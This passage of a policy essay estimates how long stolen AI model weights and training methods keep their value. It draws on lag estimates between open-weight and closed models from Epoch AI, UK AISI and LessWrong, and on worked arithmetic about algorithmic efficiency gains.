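| Estimate | Date | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

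The table doesn't show a clear trend. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the lag had shortened. Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of UK AISI's range, but it is based on different tests and a newer model.

The estimated lag can vary greatly with the choice of test. Z.ai reported in August that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and had beaten leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). But Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and Epoch AI's broader index put it six to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest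 closed American models.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are, because the models' developers can train for tests that everyone knows. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, Epoch AI's four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The post notes that some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are.

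If open models take four months to match a closed model after its release, someone who steals the closed model on release day has a four-month advantage over people who wait for a free equivalent. The advantage is six months if the theft happens two months before release, and one month if it happens three months after. The theft of an unreleased model can therefore matter much longer than the average lag suggests.

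Averages also hide large differences between models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, another LessWrong post, notes that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek produced a capable open reasoning model within four months. A thief who stole GPT-4 at its release would have kept his advantage far longer than one who stole o1-preview.

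UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began. It says the lag it has measured between closed and open models does not predict how soon open models will repeat those jumps. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the best open model then matched only closed models from early 2026. In that case, someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would still have had an advantage in the autumn.

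A stolen model can become obsolete sooner if other models are cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best available performance within a year. A gang that rents a rack of expensive chips to run a stolen model may switch to a free one that does the same work on a single card.

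Potential victims remain at risk after the thief's exclusive advantage ends, because anyone can then use the capability without supervision. UK AISI therefore describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair their weaknesses. A theft removes some of that time, since at least one attacker no longer has to wait.

### What stolen methods are worth

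Methods lose their value differently from weights. A stolen method gives no advantage over companies that have discovered it independently, though it is still worth using. Once a better one replaces it, the method is of little use, even if only one company knows it.

Suppose a developer has 10 units of computing power and methods that get 3 units of useful training from each, while a recipient has 1 unit of computing power and methods that get 1 unit of useful training from it. The developer gets 30 units of training and the recipient gets 1. If the recipient steals the developer's methods, it gets 3, and the developer's lead falls from 30-fold to 10-fold. The remaining gap is due to the developer's larger supply of chips.

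How quickly the leaked knowledge loses its value depends on whether the recipient can do its own research. Assume the developer's methods become three times as efficient every year, its old methods become public after a year, and neither side buys more chips.

| Situation | Developer | Recipient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 10 × 3 = 30 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 30 |
| Just after the theft | 10 × 3 = 30 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10 |
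| One year later, if the recipient only copies | 10 × 9 = 90 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 30 |
| One year later, if the recipient improves as fast as the developer | 10 × 9 = 90 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 10 |

A recipient that only copies the stolen methods loses its advantage within the year, because it would have learned them by then anyway. It keeps whatever it gained in the meantime, such as a model it trained or customers it won. If the developer would otherwise have kept the methods secret for three years, the advantage would have lasted that long.

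A recipient with good researchers can build on the stolen methods. If it then improves as fast as the developer, it stays at a tenth of the developer's level instead of a thirtieth, and the theft has a lasting effect. Most recipients would probably fall between these two outcomes. Testing new methods takes computing power, and this recipient has only a tenth as much as the developer.

The assumption about chips is generous to the recipient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, on top of a threefold annual gain from better methods. Together these multiply the developer's effective computing power by about 15 a year, so it triples roughly every five months. If the recipient can't buy more chips but its methods keep up, the gap still grows from tenfold to fiftyfold within a year.

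### How fast methods improve

The threefold annual gain is the same estimate as RAND's eight-month halving of computing needs, and it is uncertain. Its source, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives a 95 per cent range of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement each year. An earlier study of image recognition from 2012 to 2019, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, found a halving time of 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the current rate was about fourfold a year.

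A threefold advantage lasts about two years if others improve 1.7-fold a year, one year if they improve threefold, and about eight months if they improve 5.3-fold. These estimates cover different tasks and periods, and all are averages over many methods, so none shows how long a particular stolen method stays valuable.

The gain may also depend on how much computing power the recipient has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important methods from 2012 to 2023 in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the improvement that others had estimated. Much of the rest came from methods whose benefits grow with computing power, above all the transformer. They concluded that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed. The stolen methods might therefore make training only 1.5 times as efficient for a recipient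 with a tenth of the developer's chips. In the example above, the gap would then fall from 30 to 20 instead of to 10.
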